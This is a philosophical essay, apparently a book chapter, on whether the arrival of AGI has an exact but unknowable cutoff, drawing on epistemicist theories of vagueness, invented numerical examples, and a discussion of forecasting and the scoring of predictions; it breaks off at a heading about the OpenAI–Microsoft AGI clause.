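For "tall", the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* contrasts a step, where the word suddenly starts to apply at one height, with a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve comes from a threshold that varies around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, so the chance that a man exceeds it is about 16% at 175 centimetres and 84% at 185. A survey about AGI might well produce a similar curve. Suppose that each speaker has her own threshold, and that these vary around a score of 60 with a standard deviation of 5. Different rules for combining the same answers then give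 different cutoffs:

| A system is AGI if the share of speakers who would call it AGI is at least | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| one half | 60.0 |
| two thirds | 62.2 |
| nine tenths | 66.4 |

Asking more people would make the curve more precise, but it would not show which rule is right, or whether the right rule resembles any of these.

Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve, and the app takes account of the lighting and your conversation and answers that it is lavender. They admit that no such app exists, but they think it is technologically possible. It might use a system that answers questions in ordinary language, a classifier that sorts examples, or an "artificial theorist" that finds general laws, as existing programs have found equations of motion in records of moving objects. Anyone can now ask a chatbot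 whether the wall is mauve, but it is difficult to know whether the answer is right.

A classifier learns from examples for which people have the right answers, such as photographs that do or do not show a cat. Engineers could train one on clear cases of AGI and clear cases of systems that fall short, and it would draw a line somewhere in between. Another classifier might draw the line somewhere else and still get every clear case right. Engineers could only choose between the two by checking them on borderline cases, for which nobody has the right answers.

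Kerr and Scharp's real-life example has the same weakness. Botanists in Nanjing labelled the plants in an arboretum, and researchers have used such collections to train programs that identify plants better than many experts. Kerr and Scharp describe a plant that experts cannot classify even though they know its genetics and biochemistry. A program trained on the experts' other classifications identifies it as an orchid, and Kerr and Scharp conclude that "orchid" has become less vague. But people trust such a program because it has been right about plants that botanists could classify independently. If botanists know all about this plant and still cannot classify it, they have no way to check the program's answer.

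The app partly answers Wright's complaint that we have no clear conception of what locating a cutoff would be. Somebody would locate it by recording usage and applying the rule by which usage fixes meaning. But nobody knows the rule or how to test a proposed one, so more data would not remove this obstacle.

### Mistakes in the record

People often apply words wrongly. Williamson points out that some people look thinner than they are, and that speakers may have mistaken ideas about what size is normal. In September 2026, some people may have called Astra AGI because they had seen the score of 99.9% and did not know that it depended on features designed by OpenAI. A calculation that counted everything people said would include these errors.

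More information would remove many of the speakers' mistakes. Researchers could give less weight to speakers who were wrong about a system's scores, or give everybody the correct scores and ask again. Williamson objects that perfect information would give ordinary speakers more statistics than they could handle. This is a bigger problem for AGI than for thinness, since a full account of a system's abilities would include thousands of results.

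Other mistakes would be harder to remove. Suppose a system scores 61 and a fully informed engineer calls it AGI. She is wrong if the cutoff is 62.3 but right if it is 60. Researchers would need to know the cutoff to tell whether to exclude her judgement.

Kerr and Scharp think that mistakes don't matter, because people who take a window for a door still agree about what follows from "this is a window". They add that an orchid would still be an orchid even if a botanist denied it. That is convincing for plain mistakes like these. But in a borderline case of AGI, nobody can tell whether an unusual judgement is a mistake or part of what fixes the meaning of "AGI".

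### Technological epistemicism

If people learned to find cutoffs, an epistemicist who defines vagueness as ignorance that nobody can overcome would have to say that words were no longer vague. Kerr and Scharp prefer to say that the words were vague until then, and that vagueness is ignorance that technology can reduce. They call this view technological epistemicism. Its strongest form is the prediction that people, or other intelligent beings like them, will eventually eliminate every borderline case. Kerr and Scharp do not claim to know whether this is true.

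In the earlier invented example, nobody could know whether a system scoring within 4 points of the cutoff was AGI, which left an uncertain band of 8 points. If a machine partly succeeded and found the cutoff to within half a point, the band would shrink to one point. At 8 points of progress a year, the period in which nobody could know whether AGI existed would fall from a year to about six and a half weeks.

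Kerr and Scharp say that slightly reducing the vagueness of even one word would refute epistemicism. This seems too quick, because an epistemicist could reply that systems outside the narrower borderline band are no longer borderline, and that whether those inside it are AGI is as unknowable as before.

They prefer a more cautious view. They suspect that usage settles some borderline cases, although nobody has worked out how, and that in others usage leaves the answer open or the world itself is indeterminate. Data would help only with the first kind. On this view, "AGI" has a narrower borderline region than it seems to, but no exact cutoff. This is more believable than the prediction that every borderline case will disappear, because people's use of "AGI" seems to leave so much open.

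In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) discuss what it means to call an AI system safe. They take epistemicism to imply that more information may help reveal where a boundary is "or could be drawn". Williamson's theory does not imply this, and finding a boundary differs from choosing where to draw one. They associate epistemicism with preference learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. They object that the relevant behaviour may be hard to observe, and that people may have good reasons not to want it observed.

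People would not learn the cutoff from a machine, even a correct one, if they did not believe it. Kerr and Scharp imagine a hospital where an algorithm recommends leaving a patient untreated. The family would want the reason for this decision, and would not accept "the algorithm said so" or a general assurance that its decisions benefit the community. Likewise, a company whose model scored 62.2 would want to know why AGI began at 62.3.

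Kerr and Scharp therefore think that people will accept a machine's verdicts about meaning only if it can explain them in human terms. One existing method, SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to a result. It might show that narrow leaves and flower colour counted most in classifying a plant, or that poor memory outweighed good programming in classifying an AI system. This would explain how the machine reached its verdict but not why the verdict was correct, since a machine that put the cutoff at 65 could give an equally clear explanation.

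### Whether any mind could know

Sorensen thinks no technology could find the cutoff. He calls a case relatively borderline when one method of inquiry fails to settle it but another might. A boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. A case is absolutely borderline when no possible method would settle it. In a review that shares the title of Sorensen's book *Vagueness and Contradiction*, Beall writes that Sorensen holds that only absolute borderline cases make a word vague, while Williamson explains ignorance relative to a particular kind of mind, such as ours. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Vagueness and Contradiction”*, writes that in Sorensen's view not even God could know.

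One of Sorensen's two arguments for this starts from a card with "the sentence on the other side of this card is false" written on both sides. If each sentence is true or false, then one is true and the other false. But the two sides are exactly alike, so nothing could make one sentence true rather than the other. Sorensen concludes that some truths have nothing that makes them true, and suggests that truths about borderline cases are like this. Jago (2013) explains in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism* that a belief in such a truth could only be a lucky guess. On this view, the cutoff for AGI could have been 62.4 instead of 62.3 with every other fact the same, including all facts about usage, so even a perfect record of usage would not help us find it.

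Jago objects that this would give the clear cases a boundary that is not vague at all. On Sorensen's theory, a truth about a system's status is definite when some fact makes it true. Jago argues that if such a fact exists, it is definite that it exists, and definite that it makes the statement true. With D again for "it is definite that", it follows that

$$D\,p \rightarrow D\,D\,p$$

So no system could be a borderline case of being *definitely* AGI. But it is as hard to say where the definite cases begin as where AGI begins, and Sorensen himself accepts that "borderline" is vague.

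His other argument is that anyone who understands a vague word must believe of each small step that it makes no difference. For "noonish", this means believing that if one moment is noonish, so is the moment a second later. One of these beliefs is false, and holding it prevents people from knowing where the boundary is. Weatherson answers that this is at best a reason for people to have such beliefs, since they gain many true beliefs and only one false one. God has no such reason, and an epistemicist should not find it odd that God knows more about our language than we do. A machine that calculated the cutoff would not need the false belief either.

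Williamson does not rule out that other minds could know the cutoff, which fits better with the idea that usage fixes it. If usage does fix the cutoff, a mind that knew all of usage and the rule by which usage determines meaning could work out where AGI begins.

### What would happen if somebody published the cutoff

Suppose a research group somehow finds and publishes the true cutoff for AGI, 62.3. Companies, investors and governments care which systems people call AGI, so they would react to the announcement, and their reactions would be part of the usage that fixes the cutoff. By contrast, few people would change how they talk if they read that mauve began at a certain wavelength.

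*The omniscient speaker puzzle* (Domosławski 2024) revisits Sennet's puzzle about a speaker who secretly holds a word's cutoff steady. In this version, Barney keeps the cutoff for "rich" at $40,000. If he announced the figure, others could know it, because he would be a reliable source, and they would stop treating "rich" as vague. If he announced only that he was holding the cutoff steady, they would treat it as a boundary they had yet to discover. The research group is in a weaker position than Barney, because it has measured the cutoff but does not control it.

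Let p be the figure the group publishes and c(p) the cutoff after everybody has reacted. The published figure stays correct only if

$$c(p) = p$$

Suppose first that people defer to the group to some degree a, between 0 and 1, so that the cutoff moves part of the way to whatever figure it publishes:

$$c(p) = 62.3 + a\,(p - 62.3)$$

If the group publishes 62.3, the cutoff stays there. If it publishes 65 by mistake and people defer halfway, the cutoff moves to 63.65. If they defer completely, it moves to 65. Any figure would then become correct once published, so the group would in effect be choosing the cutoff. People might never notice that the cutoff had moved. Sorensen observes that a speaker who gives "decapitate" a new meaning may seem to be applying what she already knew about the old one.

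People might instead resist the published figure. Suppose the best system scores 64. If the group publishes 62.3, that system counts as AGI, and people who find this absurd start using the word more strictly, which raises the cutoff to 65. If the group foresees this and publishes 65, the system falls short, nobody objects, and the cutoff stays at 62.3. If publishing any figure up to 64 raises the cutoff to 65, and publishing any higher figure leaves it at 62.3, whatever the group publishes will be wrong.

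That happens because the reaction changes suddenly at 64. If it changed continuously with the published figure, at least one figure would stay correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, c(0) is at least 0 and c(100) is at most 100, so the curve c(p) must meet the line c = p somewhere. It might meet the line at several points, and the group would then decide which became the cutoff.

A machine could also measure usage continuously and publish a new figure for the cutoff every week, which might keep up with gradual changes in usage. But if everybody consulted it before calling a system AGI, they would only be repeating its answers, and it would have no independent usage left to measure.

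Publishing the group's original figure would change only how people used "AGI" afterwards, so it wouldn't make the figure wrong about the past. People could still know that a system built in 2026 was AGI in the sense the word had then, even if they no longer used it that way.

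## Whether disputes over arrival are factual and permanently unresolvable

Even if nobody ever finds the cutoff, people could settle most of the 2026 arguments about AGI, because those were mainly about what the machines can do and what "AGI" means. Epistemicism predicts permanent ignorance only when people agree about both and still disagree about whether the term applies.

### Disputes about machines, meanings and borderline cases

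Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told ACS that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He and Brockman may mean different things by "AGI", but this claim is about what Astra can do, so people could test it without knowing where AGI begins. One clear example would prove Walsh right, and although it would take many more tests to prove him wrong, each would provide evidence.

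Evidence of this sort has already overturned one of ARC Prize's expectations. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation thought AI would still need more moves than people, even in games it solved. It had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded the median number of moves for each level. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize now thinks its expectation holds only for programs that search by brute force.

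Claims about the whole range of human abilities are harder to check. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which classifies the abilities an AGI should match, finds that existing tests do not cover all of them and lack reliable comparisons with people. This ignorance could last for years, but more testing would reduce it.

Other disputes are about what "AGI" means. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an essay in *Nature*, uses the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and does not count slow learning against a system. A reader's comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the essay's comparison with chess, in which a master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed one. ARC Prize, however, makes efficient learning part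 of its definition of AGI. So a model that can do nearly everything a person can, but needed vastly more examples to learn it, could be AGI by the first definition and not by the second. The two sides could agree on every fact about the model, and once each had said what it meant by "AGI", they would disagree only about which meaning is more useful.

Clarifying what each side means sometimes leaves a question about the machines unanswered. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, also on Daily Nous, that a large enough table with a stored reply to every possible message could do any task through a keyboard, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks an intelligent system has to produce its answers in a way appropriately similar to how people do. If both sides distinguished the ability to do tasks from intelligence in Maudlin's sense, they could still disagree about how similar language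 models' internal processes are to people's, which is a question for research into how the models work.

People may also keep arguing over a word after everyone has explained what they mean by it. Aguilera Briones compares "AGI" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which come mostly from politics, art and morality. Competent speakers argue endlessly about such concepts because the words express approval as well as describe. His example is a research team's 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The team and its critics largely agreed about what the model had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence. If he is right, people could argue about AGI forever even if the word had no hidden cutoff, so the fact that they keep arguing is not evidence for epistemicism.

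The consultancy Forrester came closest in 2026 to the kind of dispute epistemicists have in mind. Its definition of AGI, published in August 2025, requires software to learn new skills, collaborate and build tools. Forrester judged that Astra was "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three. For example, Astra learned from its mistakes during a game but lost what it had learned when the run ended. Forrester decided that this was enough. A second analyst could accept the same definition and the same facts about Astra but think that such short-lived learning falls just short. Another test would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree about what Astra learned and how long it lasted. An epistemicist would say that one of them is right but neither can know which.

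Even this may be partly a dispute about meaning. "Learning a skill" sometimes implies keeping it and sometimes doesn't, and if the two analysts are using the phrase differently, they can resolve that part by saying which sense they mean. Disputes purely about a borderline case are hard to find in 2026, because few people fixed a definition and nobody had all the facts. They could become more common as definitions and tests improve, since the other sources of disagreement would shrink.

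### Factual and resolvable

A dispute is factual if a fact makes one side right, and resolvable if there is some way of reaching an answer. A dispute can have either property without the other. Suppose two historians disagree about whether Alan Turing had an odd number of coins in his pocket at noon on New Year's Day 1950. One of them is right, but if nobody counted the coins, no research will show which. A couple who disagree about what to call their boat can resolve the matter by tossing a coin, even though there was never a fact about its correct name.

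Epistemicists think that a dispute about a borderline system is like the one about Turing's coins. On MacFarlane's view, it is more like naming the boat, because the speakers have not yet settled whether to count the system as AGI. Wright prefers to treat a borderline case as one that has been left open, so it is consistent to suppose that either engineer in a dispute is right, but he will not say that one of them must be. If being borderline ruled out both being AGI and not being AGI, he would say, then both engineers would be mistaken and the matter would be settled after all.

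The claim that disputes over AGI's arrival are factual but permanently unresolvable has two parts that need separate defences. The arguments about bivalence and usage concern whether there is a fact, while those about margins for error concern whether anybody could know it.

"Unresolvable" also needs qualifying, since there are at least four ways to resolve a question:

| Way of resolving it | Does epistemicism rule this out for a borderline system? |
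|---|---|
| People know the answer now | yes |
| People know the answer later | yes, if they form their beliefs roughly as people do now |
| Other minds know the answer | no |
| People decide what to count as AGI | no, but the decision does not reveal the earlier answer |

Epistemicists are most convincing about the present. Anyone who names an exact cutoff now is guessing, and wouldn't know it was right even if it were. Their claim that the cutoff will never be known is weaker because, as the debate over records of usage showed, they have not ruled out that somebody will find a better method of locating it.

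Williamson allows that another kind of mind could know the cutoff. If such a mind told people the answer, they could come to know it too, provided they had good reason to trust that mind. Without such a reason, they would be no closer to resolving their dispute, even though the mind knew the answer.

Two companies could end a dispute over whether Alpha, which scores 64, is AGI by agreeing to count any system that scores 65 or more. On MacFarlane's view, there may have been no other kind of answer to find. An epistemicist would say that the companies have replaced their question with an easier one, and that Alpha may be AGI in the sense they used before.

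### What later speakers could know about the date

People often expect historians to settle such questions once enough time has passed. The earlier numerical example shows how far historians could get. As before, the cutoff is 62.3, and people could easily have used "AGI" in a way that put it up to 4 points higher or lower. Suppose now that the best system scores 50.3 at year 0 and that the top score rises steadily by 8 points a year, so that after t years it is

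$$s(t) = 50.3 + 8t$$

The best system reaches 58.3 at year 1, the cutoff at year 1.5, and 66.3 at year 2. AGI therefore arrives at year 1.5.

A historian in year 10 who has a complete record of the scores and still uses "AGI" in the same sense can't know that AGI arrived at year 1.5, because usage could easily have put the arrival anywhere from year 1 to year 2. She can know that AGI arrived within a given period only if that period includes the whole span from year 1 to year 2.

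She can know, for example, that AGI arrived between years 0.4 and 2.6. This period is longer than it strictly needs to be, and the extra length is useful. To know that she knows, she needs a second margin of 4 points at each end, so the period must start when the top score is below 54.3 and finish when it is at least 70.3. The top score passes those figures at years 0.5 and 2.5. At year 0.4 it is 53.5, and at year 2.6 it is 71.1, so the longer period is safe enough for her to know that she knows. (This leaves aside the vagueness of "know" itself.)

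In general, with a cutoff c, a margin m, a starting score s₀ and progress of v points a year, n levels of knowledge require a period that covers everything from

$$\frac{c - nm - s_0}{v} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{c + nm - s_0}{v}$$

Its length is at least 2nm/v years. In the example, this minimum is one year for knowing when AGI arrived, two for knowing that one knows, and three for the next level.

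| Claim made in year 10 | Is it true? | Can anyone know whether it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI existed by year 3 | yes | yes |
| AGI arrived between years 0.4 and 2.6 | yes | yes |
| AGI arrived between years 1.2 and 1.8 | yes | no |
| AGI arrived after year 1.6 | no | no |
| AGI arrived at year 1.5 | yes | no |

A historian in year 1,000 could not date AGI's arrival any more precisely. Historians might normally date an event more closely by finding another letter or diary, but this historian already has all the scores. Similarly, a botanist with a perfect record of every ancestor of every furze bush, the shrub in Williamson's example, might still be unable to say which plant was the first furze bush.

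The same holds for naming the first AGI. Suppose companies release a new best model every three months, and the five models from year 1 to year 2 score 58.3, 60.3, 62.3, 64.3 and 66.3. The third model is the first AGI, but any of the five would have been the first if people had used the word "AGI" slightly differently. Historians can narrow the candidates to these five and no further. To also know that their list is right, they must expand it to the nine models from year 0.5 to year 2.5.

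### When people later agree

By year 10, everybody may agree about when AGI arrived. This need not mean they have discovered the answer to the earlier question, because they may have changed what they mean by "AGI".

Suppose people gradually come to use "AGI" more loosely, so that by year 10 the cutoff is 54.3, with the same margin of 4 points. They can now know that any system scoring at least 58.3 is AGI as they use the word. The model released at year 1.25 scored 60.3, so they agree that it was AGI and write this in their textbooks. But when the model came out, two engineers argued about whether it reached the older cutoff of 62.3. The engineer who said it was not AGI was right, and this is consistent with the textbooks because they use the word in its looser sense.

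The new agreement doesn't help answer the engineers' question either. The model still scores 60.3, within 4 points of the old cutoff. But because the word looks the same, people in year 10 might easily conclude that the sceptics were wrong.

Agreement can also come from new evidence. If later researchers find that everybody had underestimated the model, and that it actually scores 75, they have answered the engineers' question without changing the meaning of "AGI". A partial test of why people came to agree would be to give people in year 10 the results that the engineers had at the time. If they confidently call a model with those results AGI, when people in year 1.25 hesitated, the meaning of the word has probably changed.

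People may also stop arguing because they lose interest. According to ACS, Altman said in 2026 that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that it would not matter if somebody declared it had arrived. If everyone agreed, the dispute would end without anyone having settled whether AGI had arrived.

Later opinion could settle the earlier question if someone used "the first AGI" to mean whichever system people will call by that name in ten years. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a point in time "that everyone agrees" was AGI. His remark might suggest a meaning of this kind, since it makes agreement the sign of arrival, but a sign of arrival need not be part of what the word means. Mollick's definition compares a system with experts and does not mention later opinion, so future agreement could not make a system AGI in his sense.

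### Whether a truth beyond all evidence is empty

Many people will feel that if no evidence could ever show whether Alpha is AGI, there is no fact about whether it is. Wright expresses a similar suspicion when he calls epistemicism an invitation to "semantic mysticism".

It can't be right, however, that every truth is knowable. Suppose the number of coins in Turing's pocket was odd and that nobody has ever known this or ever will. Let P stand for "the number was odd" and K for "somebody at some time knows that". Then the following is true:

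$$P \land \neg K P$$

But nobody could know it:

1. Suppose somebody knows that P and that nobody ever knows that P.
2. Then she knows that P.
3. She also knows that nobody ever knows that P. Since people can know only what is true, nobody ever knows that P.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

This argument is called the paradox of knowability, and Williamson mentions it in his reply to Yli-Vakkuri. It shows that if there are any truths that nobody ever knows, then there are truths that nobody could know. This does not make the truth about the coins meaningless or mysterious.

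A critic can accept this and still suggest that every truth that does not mention knowledge is knowable. Anybody who had looked in Turing's pocket could have known that the number of coins was odd. The only thing that nobody could know is the combined statement that the number was odd and that nobody ever knows it, because part of that statement is about knowledge. The argument about the coins does not refute the critic's narrower principle, which would still count against epistemicism because "Alpha is AGI" does not mention knowledge. The paradox therefore removes one general objection to unknowable truths but gives no reason to think that any truth about Alpha is unknowable.

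Wright also points out that we can easily imagine evidence about the coins, such as a diary or a witness, but nobody has any idea what would justify even a tentative belief that AGI begins at 62.3 and not at 62.4. He adds that Williamson's appeal to margins does not explain this by itself, because margins are conditions on knowledge, and a belief can be justified without being knowledge, as some false beliefs are. Wright suggests a simpler explanation, that our standards of justification do not distinguish neighbouring cases. An epistemicist can accept this without giving up the cutoff.

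A better reply to the charge of emptiness is that "this system is AGI" can be tested in clear cases. Engineers can find out that a system scoring 20 is not AGI and that one scoring 90 is. If the words mean the same thing when applied to Alpha, the claim that Alpha is AGI is not meaningless just because Alpha is close to the cutoff.

An epistemicist can't give an example of a truth she considers unknowable. Wright observes that nobody can identify a statement that is true but not definitely true, because whatever entitles people to accept the statement also entitles them to accept that it is definitely true. An epistemicist can consistently say that some systems are AGI although nobody can know that they are. But if she said "Alpha is AGI, and nobody can know that it is", she would be claiming to know something that, by her own account, she can't. Her case must therefore rest entirely on general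 arguments.

The complaint that such a truth is useless has more force, since engineers who have all the test results would learn nothing new from it about what Alpha can do. But many truths are useless, and whether this one exists depends on whether bivalence holds and whether usage really fixes a cutoff. Wright accepts that if the arguments for exact boundaries had worked, philosophers would have to look for an explanation of how vague words refer to exact properties. He calls epistemicism mystical because he thinks those arguments fail.

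### What people can still test

When a system is borderline, we can still investigate nearly every other question about it. AGI Society gives an example from the dispute over Huang's announcement. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed ten very different tasks and said that managing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's general intelligence. Forrester objected that several of the tasks seemed to require superintelligence. But people who disagree about what passing would prove can still find out whether Astra passes.

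They can also use a numerical score. In *A Definition of AGI*, the source of the battery of tests described earlier, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divided human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Other researchers can check those scores, or predict when a model will reach 90%, without deciding exactly what score a system needs to be AGI.

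Vague claims often become testable when somebody answers a few questions about them. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", at what, and with which tools. Majumdar similarly argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. ARC Prize dealt with this difficulty by comparing Astra with the median player among those who had completed each level. The result has a clear meaning, though it doesn't show how Astra compares with chess champions or with people who gave up.

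Dividing a large claim into stages can also help. In her University of California report on the *Nature* essay, Erika Johnson describes how Chen and colleagues separate adequate conversation, expert performance and revolutionary discoveries. They think current models have reached the first two. A critic can challenge the evidence for expert performance in a particular subject without first deciding how many subjects a general intelligence must master. Chen and colleagues also say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and that people can recognise clear cases without one. An epistemicist would reject the first claim if it means that usage doesn't fix a threshold, but could accept the second.

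It matters which system a claim is about. AGI Society points out that OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of the claims about Astra. A more powerful internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Mathematicians can check the proof, but even a correct proof would show what OpenAI's systems could do together, not what Astra could have done alone.

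Questions about the people who announce AGI also have answers. Fortune reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare that AGI had arrived. Huang did have one, because Nvidia had invested in OpenAI.

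## Belief, forecasts and contracts about an unknowable threshold

Someone who cannot know whether a system is AGI can still be more or less confident that it is. Epistemicists treat this partial confidence as ordinary uncertainty about where the cutoff lies. Most of the AGI examples here are invented or adapted, but the Metaculus forecasting question and the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft are real.

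### How confident to be

Suppose an epistemicist is sure that the cutoff lies between 56 and 68, and spreads her confidence evenly over that range. System Gamma scores 65, so it is AGI if the cutoff is 65 or lower:

$$P(\text{Gamma is AGI}) = \frac{65-56}{68-56} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75$$

She already knows Gamma's score, so more tests of Gamma would not change this figure. But the even spread is her own choice. A colleague might think the threshold more likely to be near the middle of the range, with his confidence rising linearly from 56 to a peak at 62 and then falling linearly to 68. His figure for Gamma would be 0.875. Both know everything about the system, and nobody could show whose figure was better. Wright doubted that anything could justify even a tentative belief in one exact cutoff over its neighbour. The even spread is consistent with that doubt inside the range, but Wright could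 also ask what justifies starting the range at 56.

Once she has a spread, she can use the rules of probability to combine claims. Suppose a second system scores 62, so she is 0.5 confident that it is AGI. Her confidence that both systems are AGI is also 0.5, because Gamma scores higher and so meets any cutoff that the second system meets. If two claims are independent, she multiplies her confidence in each. For example, if she is also 0.5 confident that Jones, a man of borderline height, is tall, her confidence that the second system is AGI and Jones is tall should be 0.25.

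The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thought this was the wrong answer. *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness* (Schiffer 2015) describes a rule that many degree theorists adopt from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Under this rule, a statement joining two claims with "and" is as true as the less true of them. In earlier work, Schiffer proposed that our beliefs about borderline cases follow a similar pattern. Someone who half-believes that the system is AGI and half-believes that Jones is tall may then believe to degree 0.5, rather than 0.25, that both are true.

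The difference grows with the number of claims. Suppose a definition of AGI requires expert ability in each of ten fields, and a system is borderline in all ten, at 0.5 each. If the ten cutoffs are unrelated, the epistemicist's confidence that the system is AGI is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001, so she is almost certain that it is not AGI. On Schiffer's proposal, people could be as torn about AGI as they are about each field, which seems closer to how they would react. But the epistemicist can reply that people often underestimate how fast probabilities shrink when multiplied. The cutoffs are also probably related, since the word "expert" occurs in all ten requirements. If they always moved together, her confidence would be 0.5 as well.

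Schiffer's proposal runs into trouble when vagueness mixes with ordinary ignorance. Someone who is 0.5 confident that a system is AGI tosses a coin without looking at the result. If the same rule applied to coins, they would be 0.5 confident that the coin landed heads and the system is AGI, and 0.5 confident that it landed tails and the system is AGI. These are the only two ways for the system to be AGI, and they exclude each other, so the two figures should add up to 0.5, but they add up to 1. The rule therefore can't cover coins, and people have to know how much of their doubt comes from vagueness before they can combine their beliefs. In September 2026, hardly anybody could have said how much of their doubt about Astra came from vagueness.

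The philosopher Hartry Field proposed that a person's confidence in a claim should equal their confidence that it is *determinately* true, meaning true and not borderline. Suppose an engineer thinks a system has a 30% chance of being clearly AGI, a 10% chance of clearly not being AGI, and a 60% chance of being borderline. On Field's proposal, she should be 30% confident that it is AGI and 10% confident that it is not. These add up to only 40%, although she is certain that it either is or is not AGI.

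If she is certain that the system and Jones are both borderline, and an epistemicist would put each claim at 0.5, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Claim | Ordinary probability | Schiffer's earlier proposal | Field's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is AGI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The system is not AGI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The system is AGI and Jones is tall | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Field's proposal treats a borderline case differently from a hidden coin toss. Ordinary probability gives 0.5 for both, even though the engineer knows all the relevant facts about the system and hasn't seen the coin. The drawback of Field's proposal is that she has no confidence that the system is AGI or that it isn't, yet is certain that one of these is true, which makes it hard to plan for both.

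The usual argument for ordinary probability doesn't help to choose between them. The argument is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks its rules a set of bets that loses money overall, whatever happens. But nobody can show who won a bet on whether a borderline system is AGI, so the bet never pays out.

Few decisions depend on the choice. An engineer deciding which safeguards to install needs to know what the system can do, and in these examples she knows this. If a law or contract attaches consequences to the word "AGI", she needs to predict how a court or panel will rule. That is an ordinary prediction, and she will eventually learn whether it was right.

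### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecast of when AGI will arrive usually combines a guess about progress with a guess about the cutoff. If P(s) is the chance that the best system will score s by the end of the year, the chance of AGI by then is

$$P(\text{AGI}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{cutoff} \le s)$$

Suppose Ana and Ben both spread their confidence about the cutoff evenly from 56 to 68. Ana is certain that the best system will score 65, so her forecast is 0.75. Ben thinks it is equally likely to score 62 or 68. His confidence would be 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so his forecast is also 0.75. When Ben learns the score at the end of the year, his confidence can move to 0.5 or 1. If Ana was right about the score, hers will stay at 0.75 permanently.

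Forecasters commonly grade themselves by the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.75 scores

$$(0.75-1)^2 = 0.0625 \quad\text{if yes,}\qquad (0.75-0)^2 = 0.5625 \quad\text{if no.}$$

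Under the rule, a forecaster expects the best (lowest) average score when she reports the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 0.75 and says so, her expected score is 0.1875. If she exaggerates and says 1, or plays safe and says 0.5, it is 0.25.

Nobody can apply the rule to Ana's forecast about a system that scores 65. An epistemicist has to say that the forecast still has a score, either 0.0625 or 0.5625, and that nobody will find out which. On MacFarlane's view, the forecast has no score yet, because the conversation so far is compatible with thresholds on both sides of 65. Either way, a forecaster who makes only such forecasts gets no feedback and so cannot improve.

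The obvious remedy is to stipulate an exact threshold, but that changes the question. A forecasting site might count a system as AGI if it scores at least 65 on a particular test by 31 December. Ana's 0.75 would then earn one of the two scores in January. But if she were certain that the best system would score 66, she should forecast 1 on the site's question and only about 0.83 on whether there would be AGI.

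Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question of this kind, which asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the sort that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
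- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

These conditions are much easier to check than Mollick's definition, but they can give a different answer. A system could meet all four and still be worse than most human experts at most work. The question would also exclude a system that was better than every expert if nobody had tested it on the 1984 video game. "Weakly general" accurately describes what the question measures, but people who quote the forecast as a date for AGI omit that qualification.

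The conditions also contain vague words, such as "reliably" and "robust", so someone may still have to rule on a close case. Even a numerical threshold doesn't always prevent this. Endicott begins with an Ontario regulation that forbids people in two districts to take a bullfrog unless its tibia (shin bone) is at least five centimetres long. The drafters presumably chose a length to avoid arguments over what counts as a large bullfrog, but a curved tibia might measure four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. A forecasting question on whether any model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 could have been ambiguous in the same way, since Astra passed 90% in one harness and fell well short in the other.

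It also matters whether people choose the threshold before or after they see the results. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*, they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. Nobody can fairly score a forecast about such a goal, because the people who choose the standard will already have seen the results and can set it so that those results pass or fail.

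Forecasters could avoid stipulating a single threshold by publishing the chance that the best system will reach each whole number from 56 to 68. Other people could score each forecast, and readers who wanted a date for AGI could combine the forecasts with their own views about where the cutoff lies.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

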